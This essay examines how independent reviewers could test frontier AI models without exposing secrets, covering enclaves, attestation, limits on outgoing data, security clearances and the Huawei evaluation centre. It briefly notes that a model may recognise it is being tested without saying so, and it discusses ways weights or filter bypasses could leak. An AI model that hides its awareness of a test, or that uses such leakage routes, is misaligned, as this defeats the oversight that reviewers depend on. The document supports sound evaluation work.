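The operator of an ordinary server can read whatever the server is processing and secretly run a different program from the one a customer asked for. Enclaves are meant to prevent both. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A separate, temporary key encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory and disappears when the enclave shuts down.

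The signatures make attestation possible. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of that layer, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes in any way. The chip signs the hashes, and an outsider can compare them with the hashes of the software they expected.

In a double-blind test, neither side sees the other's secrets. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the procedure is roughly this:

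1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the reviewer gathers the test questions and scoring code. Each can give the other a mock version to work with.
2. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks for an attestation and checks the hashes. The request includes a fresh number, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
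4. Each side sends its code and its encrypted secrets into the enclave.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves or rejects it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the recipients both sides chose, and shuts down.

A matching hash proves only that the enclave is running a particular program, so somebody still has to check what that program does. The best way is to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same hash. The reviewer can then compile it or ask someone they trust to do so. If the program has been substituted, even one honest outsider can expose this by getting a different hash.

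Publishing everything is difficult when the code itself contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that those parts call only functions on an approved list. An approved function might add two arrays of numbers, but none can send data out of the enclave. Software checks the hidden parts against the list, so each side can tell, without seeing the other's hidden code, that it cannot leak secrets.

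A binding review also needs rules to stop the developer from blocking tests. The developer approves the code before seeing the result, so it cannot suppress a bad score, but it could reject a test it expects the model to fail. If it hosts the enclave, it could also switch the machine off during a test. The neutral person who settles secrecy disputes could also rule on rejected tests, and the reviewer could count an unexplained interruption against the developer.

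### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, software that lets organisations run programs on data they are not allowed to see. In 2024 it tried an enclave test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an experiment that used no confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, whose weights are public, in place of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a chip for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher could write the test code using mock versions of the model and questions, and both organisations had to approve the code before the enclave ran it on the actual files.

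The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) concludes that the exercise showed a government body and an AI company could negotiate and enforce joint control over an evaluation.

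The pilot did not show whether either organisation would trust the system with something valuable. The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a proprietary model. The pilot also ran on a single chip. In a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model's design.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind tests

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem to an exam whose questions a student has already seen. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model Google already sold to customers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft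 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts had been held in reserve, so no model had ever processed them, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave on an H100 GPU in its own cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. The Singapore institute used a private set of prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

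The technical report by Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for the organisations involved, does not give scores, the number of prompts or the running time. It shows that a developer and a reviewer were willing to put real secrets into an enclave and could complete a test. Without scores, readers cannot tell whether the model behaved as it does through Google's ordinary interface.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Google's code for running the model included proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything or check it all against an approved list. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

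Google therefore owned the model, operated the cloud and verified the attestation. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not colluding against the user, and here the operator was also the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. AVERI had more protection than a promise to delete logs would give, but it still had to trust Google at several points. Google took less risk because its weights stayed in its own cloud. Google's risk matters more for the secrecy objection, which is about the developer's secrets.

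Later tests could have Intel verify the attestation instead of Google. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in June that customers of the same Google enclave product could choose this option.

The 2024 pilot and the Google tests showed how to keep a reviewer's questions secret during black-box testing. This is useful, but a reviewer who only sends prompts doesn't need the weights. Neither the pilot nor the Google tests included fine-tuning or reading the model's internals.

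### Reading a model's internals inside an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a secure interface for white-box testing, which Casper and colleagues had found missing. In its design, an enclave holds the model, and an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the reviewer's program signals from inside the model without revealing the weights. A governed egress pipeline controls what leaves the enclave and limits how much of the model anyone could extract.

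Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has described an architecture with the same main parts. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list the operations it would permit:

- **Activation capture:** recording the model's activations.
- **Representation steering:** changing the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes.
- **Expert-routing analysis:** finding out which specialised parts of the model handle an input.
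- **Input gradients:** measuring how much each part of the prompt affects the output.

To check whether a model can tell when it is being tested, for example, the reviewer's program could train a classifier on the model's activations inside the enclave and send out only the classifier's accuracy, so the reviewer would never see the activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this purpose, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

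The raw activations have to stay inside because they can reveal the model's weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) acknowledges that a user who sees all of a model's intermediate values can work out its weights with little effort, one segment at a time. Keeping the weights on a server would deter casual copying by such a user, but not a determined attempt.

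*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also includes a formal threat model, which specifies the attackers the system should withstand and what they can do. It describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, so that a developer can choose one it finds acceptable. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the instrumentation interface is a design that still needs to be built and tested.

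Pour Demain has tested part of the idea. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spanning eight NVIDIA H200 chips and read its activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Because GLM-5.1's weights are public, the trial did not show that the system could protect a secret model from a reviewer trying to extract it. McCann-Sayles and Verma have a commercial interest in the result because their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used.

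*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

### How much a limit on outgoing data protects

A limit on outgoing data can protect weights even if a reviewer's program is malicious. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Under a cap of *C* bytes a day, taking a complete copy of a model of *S* bytes requires at least *S*/*C* days.

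If a model is one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and at most 10 megabytes (10⁷ bytes) of data can leave each day, copying the model would take 10¹²/10⁷ = 100,000 days, or about 274 years. In a 30-day review, at most 300 megabytes could leave, which is 0.03% of the model's size.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines the danger that a thief could compress the weights before copying them, so *S* should be the compressed size. If compression reduced the model to a tenth of its size, copying it would take about 27 years. If the thief also controlled five reviewers' accounts, each with its own cap, copying would take about five and a half years. Both times are far longer than a review, but the designer should cap the reviewers' combined total.

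| What leaves | Size | Under a cap of 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 TB | 100,000 days |
| The model compressed to a tenth | 100 GB | 10,000 days |
| All activations for one token | 2 MB | 5 tokens a day |
| One score for each of 10,000 prompts | 40 KB | 0.4% of the daily cap |
| One page of text | 3 KB | About 3,300 pages a day |

The figure for activations assumes a model with 100 layers that computes 10,000 values per layer for each token (a word or part of a word) and stores each value in two bytes. That is 2 megabytes per token, so five tokens use up the daily cap. A reviewer who wants to study thousands of prompts therefore has to run the analysis inside the enclave and take out only the results, such as scores, which fit easily within the cap even for 10,000 prompts.

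The cap does almost nothing to protect a short secret. A training recipe, such as the order of the training stages and the mix of data in each, could fit on one page, and so could a reliable way around the model's filters. The simplest way to protect the recipe is to keep it off the machine, since the reviewer does not need it to run the model.

A cap on bytes also does not prevent distillation. The 300 megabytes that could leave in 30 days would hold about 50 million words of the model's answers, which might help someone train an imitation. The calculation estimates the most a thief could get of the original file, but it doesn't measure the value of what they take.

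In addition to the cap, developers can restrict the form of the output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests rate limits, quotas and fixed formats, and reports that Anthropic already uses egress limits to protect its weights. An enclave could, for instance, release only one number per prompt, which would leave little room to hide a stolen recipe. This works for tests that produce scores, but not when a person has to read the model's answers.

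If the developer reads those answers to check for stolen secrets, it can learn what the reviewer asked. If it doesn't read them, a short secret could leak. In the Google tests, Google could not see the reviewers' prompts or the answers, so it could not have screened the answers for its own secrets. A neutral person could screen a sample, but then one more person would see those answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the risk was small because customers could already read the model's answers.

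### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have published physical attacks on the enclave hardware of major chip makers. Some let a person with access to the server forge an attestation or recover data that the enclave should protect. Chip makers have generally treated such attacks as outside what the technology is designed to prevent.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), concluded that enclaves make attacks harder but do not protect well enough against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. It also noted that the technology lacks security certifications and said that enclaves cannot secure an entire system on their own.

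How much this matters to the developer depends on who controls the machine. If the developer hosts the enclave, only its own staff have physical access, and they already have other routes to the weights. The risk is then mainly to the reviewer, whose questions might leak and who might receive a forged attestation for a model that never ran. If the reviewer hosts the enclave, a successful attack could expose the weights, which brings back much of the risk of giving the reviewer a copy. If an independent cloud company hosts it, both sides would have to trust that company's staff.

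Testing the model on the developer's own servers best answers the secrecy objection, but it weakens the reviewer's evidence. A reviewer with a veto could reduce this problem by posting an observer beside the machine and choosing the server at short notice.

Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. It signs the certificates behind every attestation, and outsiders cannot rebuild some of its lowest-level software from source code. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same software, which makes it hard to use against one victim. A leak of the maker's keys could still undermine every enclave that relies on them. A European or Asian government may be uneasy about basing a binding decision on attestations from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which are all American companies.

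Enclaves can still be worth using despite these weaknesses. According to Irregular, RAND strongly recommends them, where available, for models that need either of the top two levels on its five-level security scale. A developer aiming for either level would have reason to use enclaves even without outside review, so their whole cost should not be attributed to review.

### Cost and speed

Enclaves now add little delay to ordinary prompts. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured an added delay of just under 1% for a fairly large model with long inputs on an H100. McCann-Sayles and Verma give 5% to 7% as typical for NVIDIA hardware in commercial use.

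In Pour Demain's trial, using an enclave added 33% to 38% to the time it took to run the model while reading its internals. A chip normally saves time by replaying a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. The tool that reads activations cannot work during the replay, so the computer has to send each instruction separately, and in an enclave those instructions cross an encrypted link.

Those percentages compare the tool inside an enclave with the same tool outside one, so they exclude the delay the tool itself causes. For one model, McCann-Sayles and Verma report 0.445 seconds for an ordinary run, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. Using the tool in an enclave therefore takes almost five times as long as an ordinary run, and the tool accounts for most of the added time. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better design could remove some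 of the delay, for example by using the slow method only for the layers under study.

People's time may cost more than computing time. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle. Checking the system itself is also laborious. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, a service for running AI on users' private data. That review excluded the underlying AMD enclave platform. A reviewer with 20 business days to decide on a release could not repeat that work for every model. It would make more sense to inspect a standard system once, then use attestation to confirm that nobody has changed it.

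The largest models run on many connected machines, but Trask and colleagues tested their method on a single chip and name larger clusters of enclaves as the next step. Their test therefore does not show how well the method would work for a new flagship model.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

A reviewer who approves a model needs to know that the developer releases the same one. An enclave can record a hash of the weights it loaded. If the released model also runs in an attested enclave, the reviewer can check that the two hashes match. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already does something similar, with a public attestation policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, its system prompt and the software that runs it.

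MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* uses the term "deployment integrity" for assurance that software is running unaltered on a chip. This assurance is difficult to provide for frontier models, partly because developers use several kinds of chip. A Substack post by elsiejang1, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reports that Google's own AI chips did not yet support enclaves, and that Anthropic runs its models on Google and Amazon chips as well as NVIDIA's. A paper by Anthropic describes a workaround that connects chips without built-in enclave support to an enclave on an ordinary processor.

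Even with suitable hardware, the hashes may differ for innocent reasons. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and they update models after release. Both change the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove deception, though a match is strong evidence that the weights are the same. The approval could list the hash of every version the developer plans to release, and the reviewer could retest some of them. The approval would also have to cover the filters and system prompt, since changing those can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

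Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the Gemini weights in the enclave matched those Google served to customers. Without attestation on the public product, a reviewer can send the same prompts to the enclave model and the public one and compare the answers. This would probably reveal a completely different model but might miss a small change. The comparison is harder for a model that the developer uses only internally, because the reviewer has no public product to test and needs access to the company's own systems.

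### Evidence that is not a model

Three of the five questions in the biological weapons example depended at least partly on documents or interviews, which an enclave test cannot replace. GovAI reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to commission an annual independent audit of their compliance with its requirements. An auditor will need company records and staff interviews for much of that work.

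A cap on outgoing data is a poor safeguard for documents, since their most valuable secrets may be only a few lines long. An AI system could read the documents inside an enclave and report what it found, though someone would have to check its accuracy. For now, a supervised room is more practical. The reviewer can read an incident report there and immediately ask the people involved what happened. The developer can inspect any notes the reviewer takes out of the room, but has to rely on the duty of confidence for what the reviewer remembers.

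## Hazardous test details and cleared reviewers

A reviewer who learns a reliable way past a model's pathogen filter can describe it from memory, however strictly the developer limits outgoing data. The main protection for such knowledge is choosing who receives it. Governments do this with security clearances, which allow a person to see classified information after a background check. Admitting only cleared reviewers would answer part of the secrecy objection, but it would also let the state decide who can review.

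### Which test details are dangerous

Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon requires the questions a weapon-maker would ask and an answer key. An accurate answer key is close to a set of instructions. WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024, covers related knowledge instead, and its most sensitive questions were removed before publication. This makes it safer to share but less direct, since a model can know the background and still be no help with the hard parts. A reviewer ruling on a release has good reason to ask the direct questions, and will then hold more dangerous material than a public benchmark contains.

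Results can be dangerous too. An overall score reveals little, but a breakdown by stage might show that the model gets beginners past one step and doesn't help with the others. An attacker could use that breakdown to learn which problems the model can help with and which need a human expert. The developer needs the same breakdown to decide where to strengthen its filters.

A bypass can stay dangerous after the developer fixes its filter, because it may also work on the models of competitors that don't know about it. The reviewer may therefore have to keep the bypass secret until every affected developer has had time to respond.

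Nuclear information has its own legal status. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this "born secret". An uncleared evaluator who writes an accurate test question about weapon design could therefore create a secret they have no right to hold. It is uncertain whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on it. Few private evaluators would want to challenge the rule in court, so testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge falls to the government and its cleared contractors.

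### Knowing the result without the method

In December 2011, a US biosecurity board considered two studies in which scientists had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It recommended that the scientists publish their conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Nobody had a working system for giving the full methods only to researchers who needed them. The following March, after reading revised papers, the board supported publication, and both papers appeared with their methods. Publishing results without the methods is much easier when a trusted group is already in place to receive the methods.

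AI developers already publish some test results without the hazardous details behind them. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had participants draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic published the ratio and kept the plans private, but whoever scored the plans had to read them.

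The table shows how the same split might work in a binding review.

| Hazardous detail | Result the decision needs | Method that a few people can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical test | Whether the model gives substantial help, and how sure the testers are | Questions, answer key and the model's answers |
| Breakdown by stage | Whether the safeguards cover the stages where the model helps | Which stages those are |
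| Bypass | Whether one exists, how often it works, and how much time and skill it takes | The prompts |
| Nuclear test | Whether the model gives out information that the government would classify | The information, and why it is sensitive |

Most of the people who vote on a release need only the middle column. A few reviewers must still see the methods so they can defend the result when a developer facing a veto disputes it. The developer's safeguards staff also need the prompts to fix the problem. If only these people see the methods, a review team of 20 might need just three or four members with clearances.

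Publishing a test result can itself help attackers. If a reviewer announced that it had blocked a model for giving good advice about a particular toxin, the announcement would point attackers towards that toxin. The reviewer could instead name a broader category, such as chemical weapons, in the public notice and identify the toxin only in the confidential decision.

### What a clearance checks and how long it takes

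A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor anyone applying for a US clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and, for Top Secret, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as loyalty, foreign influence and past handling of secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts most of these investigations. The Department of Energy grants separate clearances for Restricted Data. In the UK, a government vetting service does the checks, and the highest of the usual levels, Developed Vetting, involves a long interview about the applicant's private life and finances.

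ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, gives the latest average waits for US defence contractors' staff. The government's figures are lower, partly because they exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The table's figures for the whole process come from the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*, and those for the investigation alone come from the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the following quarter.

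| US measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff, whole process, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Investigation alone, fastest 90% | 40 days | 60 days |

The investigation accounts for less than half of the time contractors' staff wait for a security clearance. Officials then take an average of 126 days to decide a Top Secret case and 117 days to decide a Secret one.

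In Britain, Developed Vetting typically took six months at one specialist centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. That figure is five years old, and the pandemic was causing delays when the board published it in 2021.

All of these waits are longer than a review of 20 business days. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5 model on about 9 June 2026. An evaluator who applied for a Top Secret clearance that day would, at the average pace, get an answer in early February 2027. Anthropic had announced the next version, Mythos 5.1, by September 2026.

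A scheme would therefore have to clear its reviewers before it had a model for them to examine. New applicants would join a long queue. The Performance Accountability Council reports that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

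Reviewers who already hold clearances can start much sooner, because the Pentagon takes about two days to accept someone another organisation has vetted. Others could begin on less sensitive work. About 80% of US government workers who need vetting can start their jobs on a preliminary decision while the full check continues.

### What a clearance leaves out

A US clearance concerns classified information, and a developer's secrets mostly aren't classified. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That normally excludes a private company's weights and any bypass that a private evaluator discovers. The criminal penalties for leaking classified information would not apply to leaks of either, so even a cleared reviewer would have to be bound by a separate legal duty of confidence.

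The background check also does not test whether the applicant can do the work. A retired intelligence officer might pass easily without knowing how to fine-tune a model, while the best person for the job might wait a year for a decision because they have family in China.

Security clearance vetting does little to identify commercial conflicts of interest. The US questionnaire covers debts and foreign investments because they could expose someone to pressure from a foreign power, but it doesn't cover shares in an American competitor. A cleared reviewer could own stock in OpenAI while judging an Anthropic model, unless a separate conflict rule prevented it.

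Some cleared people leak. In 2022 and 2023, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance posted classified documents to a Discord group. The US now runs automated record checks on cleared people between investigations, and about 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. These checks can pick up an arrest or a new debt, but they are unlikely to reveal a plan to copy a file. They can also delay honest reviewers, since an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new programme. Industry representatives complain that they get no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts.

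### Security standards for the reviewer's own systems

Security clearance checks cover a person but not that person's computers. The evaluator Irregular could have employed only cleared staff and still left its test environment connected to the internet. Clearance can be paired with a minimum security standard that an evaluator has to meet before it receives anything sensitive.

Hurel and colleagues divide the possible safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They base them on established security principles, including giving each person the least access that the work requires, ending access on a fixed date, and assuming that an intruder is already inside. They also want the safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, so the standard could depend on what the reviewer holds:

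| What the reviewer holds | A reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| A login to the developer's interface | A physical security key, a named account for each person, automatic expiry when the review ends |
| Test results without the methods | Encrypted computers that the evaluator manages, with a record of who opens each file |
| Bypasses, answer keys and dangerous answers | Computers with no internet connection in a locked room, open only to named people |
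| Model weights | Defences at least as strong as the developer's own |

The requirements in the last row would rule out nearly every private evaluator, which is another reason for evaluators not to hold model weights. A small organisation could meet those in the third row, though they would make its work slower and more awkward.

Someone other than the evaluator should check that the evaluator meets the standard. The Pentagon runs such a programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Many of them have to meet 110 requirements, and for some contracts an outside assessor must confirm that they do. An AI scheme could accept that certificate and add checks for hazards specific to testing models. For example, before each test of hacking ability, an engineer could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment.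 This check might have exposed Irregular's mistake.

Small nonprofits would struggle to pay for all this. The public body running the scheme could fund their security or provide one secure facility for them to share. One facility would be cheaper, but a break-in there could expose several reviewers' findings at once.

### Testing inside government

Two government institutes, neither of which can veto a release, already combine technical staff with people who can see classified information. The UK's AI Security Institute has required a baseline check for new staff, preferred candidates who could pass a stricter one, and reserved higher clearances for certain roles, so most of its researchers can work without the top clearance. Its US counterpart, CAISI, leads a task force with specialists from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Hurel and colleagues note that the US government refocused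 CAISI's mandate on national security in 2025.

The most developed example of cleared testing is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. In 2024, NNSA specialists began questioning Claude in a secure environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one, such as one about nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, tested it on several hundred artificial conversations, and reported in 2025 that it was right about 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

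Anthropic got a usable filter, and the NNSA did not have to explain the weapons secrets behind the warning signs. But Anthropic can't fully check the list of warning signs. If the NNSA made it too broad, Anthropic might block harmless questions without knowing why. This matters little in a voluntary partnership, but in a binding review, a developer could lose a product launch over a finding that its staff had no permission to read. The developer would need at least one cleared employee or lawyer to challenge the finding.

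OpenAI has gone further and given a government laboratory custody of a model's weights. In 2025, it placed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the laboratory moved the machine to a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories use the model for research.

OpenAI chose to put the model at Los Alamos, and the laboratory was not reviewing it for release. Still, the arrangement makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that its weights can never safely leave its own systems. It suggests that a developer may accept outside custody when the host has guards, cleared staff and an isolated network. Even such a host can make mistakes. In 2006, police in Los Alamos found classified documents from the laboratory in the home of a contractor's former employee, who had held a clearance.

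### Britain's Huawei centre

The closest precedent for cleared reviewers of a private company's code is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010. British phone companies used a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government wanted to manage the security risks. The centre's analysts examined Huawei's source code for flaws. They needed Developed Vetting, the security clearance required for members of the intelligence services, but Huawei employed them and owned the centre.

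A parliamentary committee questioned the centre's independence in 2013 and recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, employ the staff instead. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) rejected that idea, mainly because Huawei employees would find it easier to get complete access. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated matters for outsiders, and taxpayers might have become liable for commercial losses. The review recommended closer supervision instead. GCHQ would lead the selection of senior staff, and a GCHQ official would chair a new oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

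Security vetting of the analysts protected British secrets, since they knew about unrepaired flaws in the national phone networks. Huawei had other protection for its source code, because the analysts worked for the company and its own security teams approved the building where they kept the code. No leak of that code from the centre is publicly known.

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to phone companies. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) says that the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment in 2019 and that Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. GCHQ's cyber security arm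 blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

At the end of 2018, the analysts also could not confirm that the source code they were examining in Banbury was the code behind the software running in British networks. A year later they had matched eight product builds. An AI reviewer has the same difficulty showing that the model it tested is the one the developer released. Huawei was also sometimes late in supplying what the centre needed, and missed the agreed deadline for eight of 57 requests in the 2019 audit.

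When the centre found a flaw, it normally told GCHQ's cyber security arm, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect itself first, as it did in 2019. Auditors found that Huawei had received three reports early, all about low-impact problems, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat. In an AI review, the developer would usually have to hear about a bypass first, because only the developer can repair its filters.

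The oversight board published its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 without a confidential annex. It named types of flaw, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, without showing how to exploit any particular flaw. It also explained why it could offer only "limited assurance" about Huawei equipment. Cleared reviewers can evidently give detailed public reasons, at least for flaws in phone equipment.

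The centre is much weaker evidence about binding power. Its board had no authority over what phone companies bought and no input when the government decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. The centre could show that Huawei's engineering was poor, but ministers and phone companies decided what to do about it.

### Who gets shut out

Even with a government sponsor, the Huawei centre had trouble recruiting. Its 2019 report describes the pool of skilled candidates who could pass vetting as small. The centre turned away a significant number of potential recruits because of the clearance requirement, and one person it hired later failed vetting. To manage that risk, it kept new staff under escort until they were cleared. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report* on its first year records that auditors were already concerned about delays.

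An AI scheme would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. It would compete for specialists with developers that pay far more, and normally only US citizens can get a full US clearance, which would exclude many of the people who build frontier models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid breaking the order. A clearance rule could allow a foreign engineer to train a model but not to review it.

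Civil-society groups would find it hard to take part because they need a sponsor, and a group that criticises the government may not find one. Their absence would matter most when the public distrusts both the developer and the state, because people might then believe only a reviewer with ties to neither.

Control over clearances also gives officials influence over a review's outcome. The 2013 British review noted that GCHQ could already veto appointments at the Huawei centre through vetting. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges seldom second-guess a refusal. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs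 worked. An evaluator whose business depended on clearances would have reason to avoid angering the White House by blocking a model the government wanted or passing one it disliked.

Secrecy about hazardous material can extend to the reasons for a decision. The Huawei centre's annual reports stopped appearing after 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. The centre was still working, but it was no longer clear whether it was producing reports. The earlier reports had needed no secret annex, so the change looks more like a minister's choice than a result of the reviewers' security clearance. A law on binding review could remove that choice by requiring the reviewer to publish its decision and the non-hazardous reasons by a fixed date.

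A designer can reduce the other drawbacks by requiring clearances only for the few people who handle dangerous methods. Foreign and civil-society experts could then examine governance, safeguards and overall results. An independent panel could hear appeals from reviewers who are refused clearance, and the law could set a deadline for the government's decisions. For biological tests, where the law does not automatically classify information when it is created, the scheme could run its own background checks and admit trusted foreigners.

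### The dispute over British testing

A clearance does not guarantee access, even for an ally's official reviewers. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, offering it only to a set of US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the request covered further models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

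Officials wanted US systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern about a model that is good at finding software flaws, since defenders benefit from a head start. But a senior official told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", a claim to priority that doesn't depend on the risk. Neither reason involved poor security at the British institute, so better vetting or stronger computer defences there would not have met the American demand.

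The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Reports of the request and its reversal appeared only 17 days apart, but in September the institute lost the chance to test at least one important model before release.

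Testing in sequence could also cause long delays. If the British institute had to wait until the US framework's 30 days ended and then took 20 business days, the two reviews would take about 58 days in total. They would take about 30 days if they ran at the same time.

The delay would be harder to resolve if the British review were binding. A developer might need Britain's approval to sell a model there while its own government forbade it to hand the model over. The Huawei centre had a milder version of this problem in 2019, when US sanctions on Huawei also covered the centre and held up some of its testing equipment. Britain could wait to start the review period until its institute received the model, but that would only delay the British release. To avoid the conflict, the two governments would have to agree in advance on when each could test and whether each would accept people the other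 had cleared.

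## Checking summaries and redacted reports against raw material

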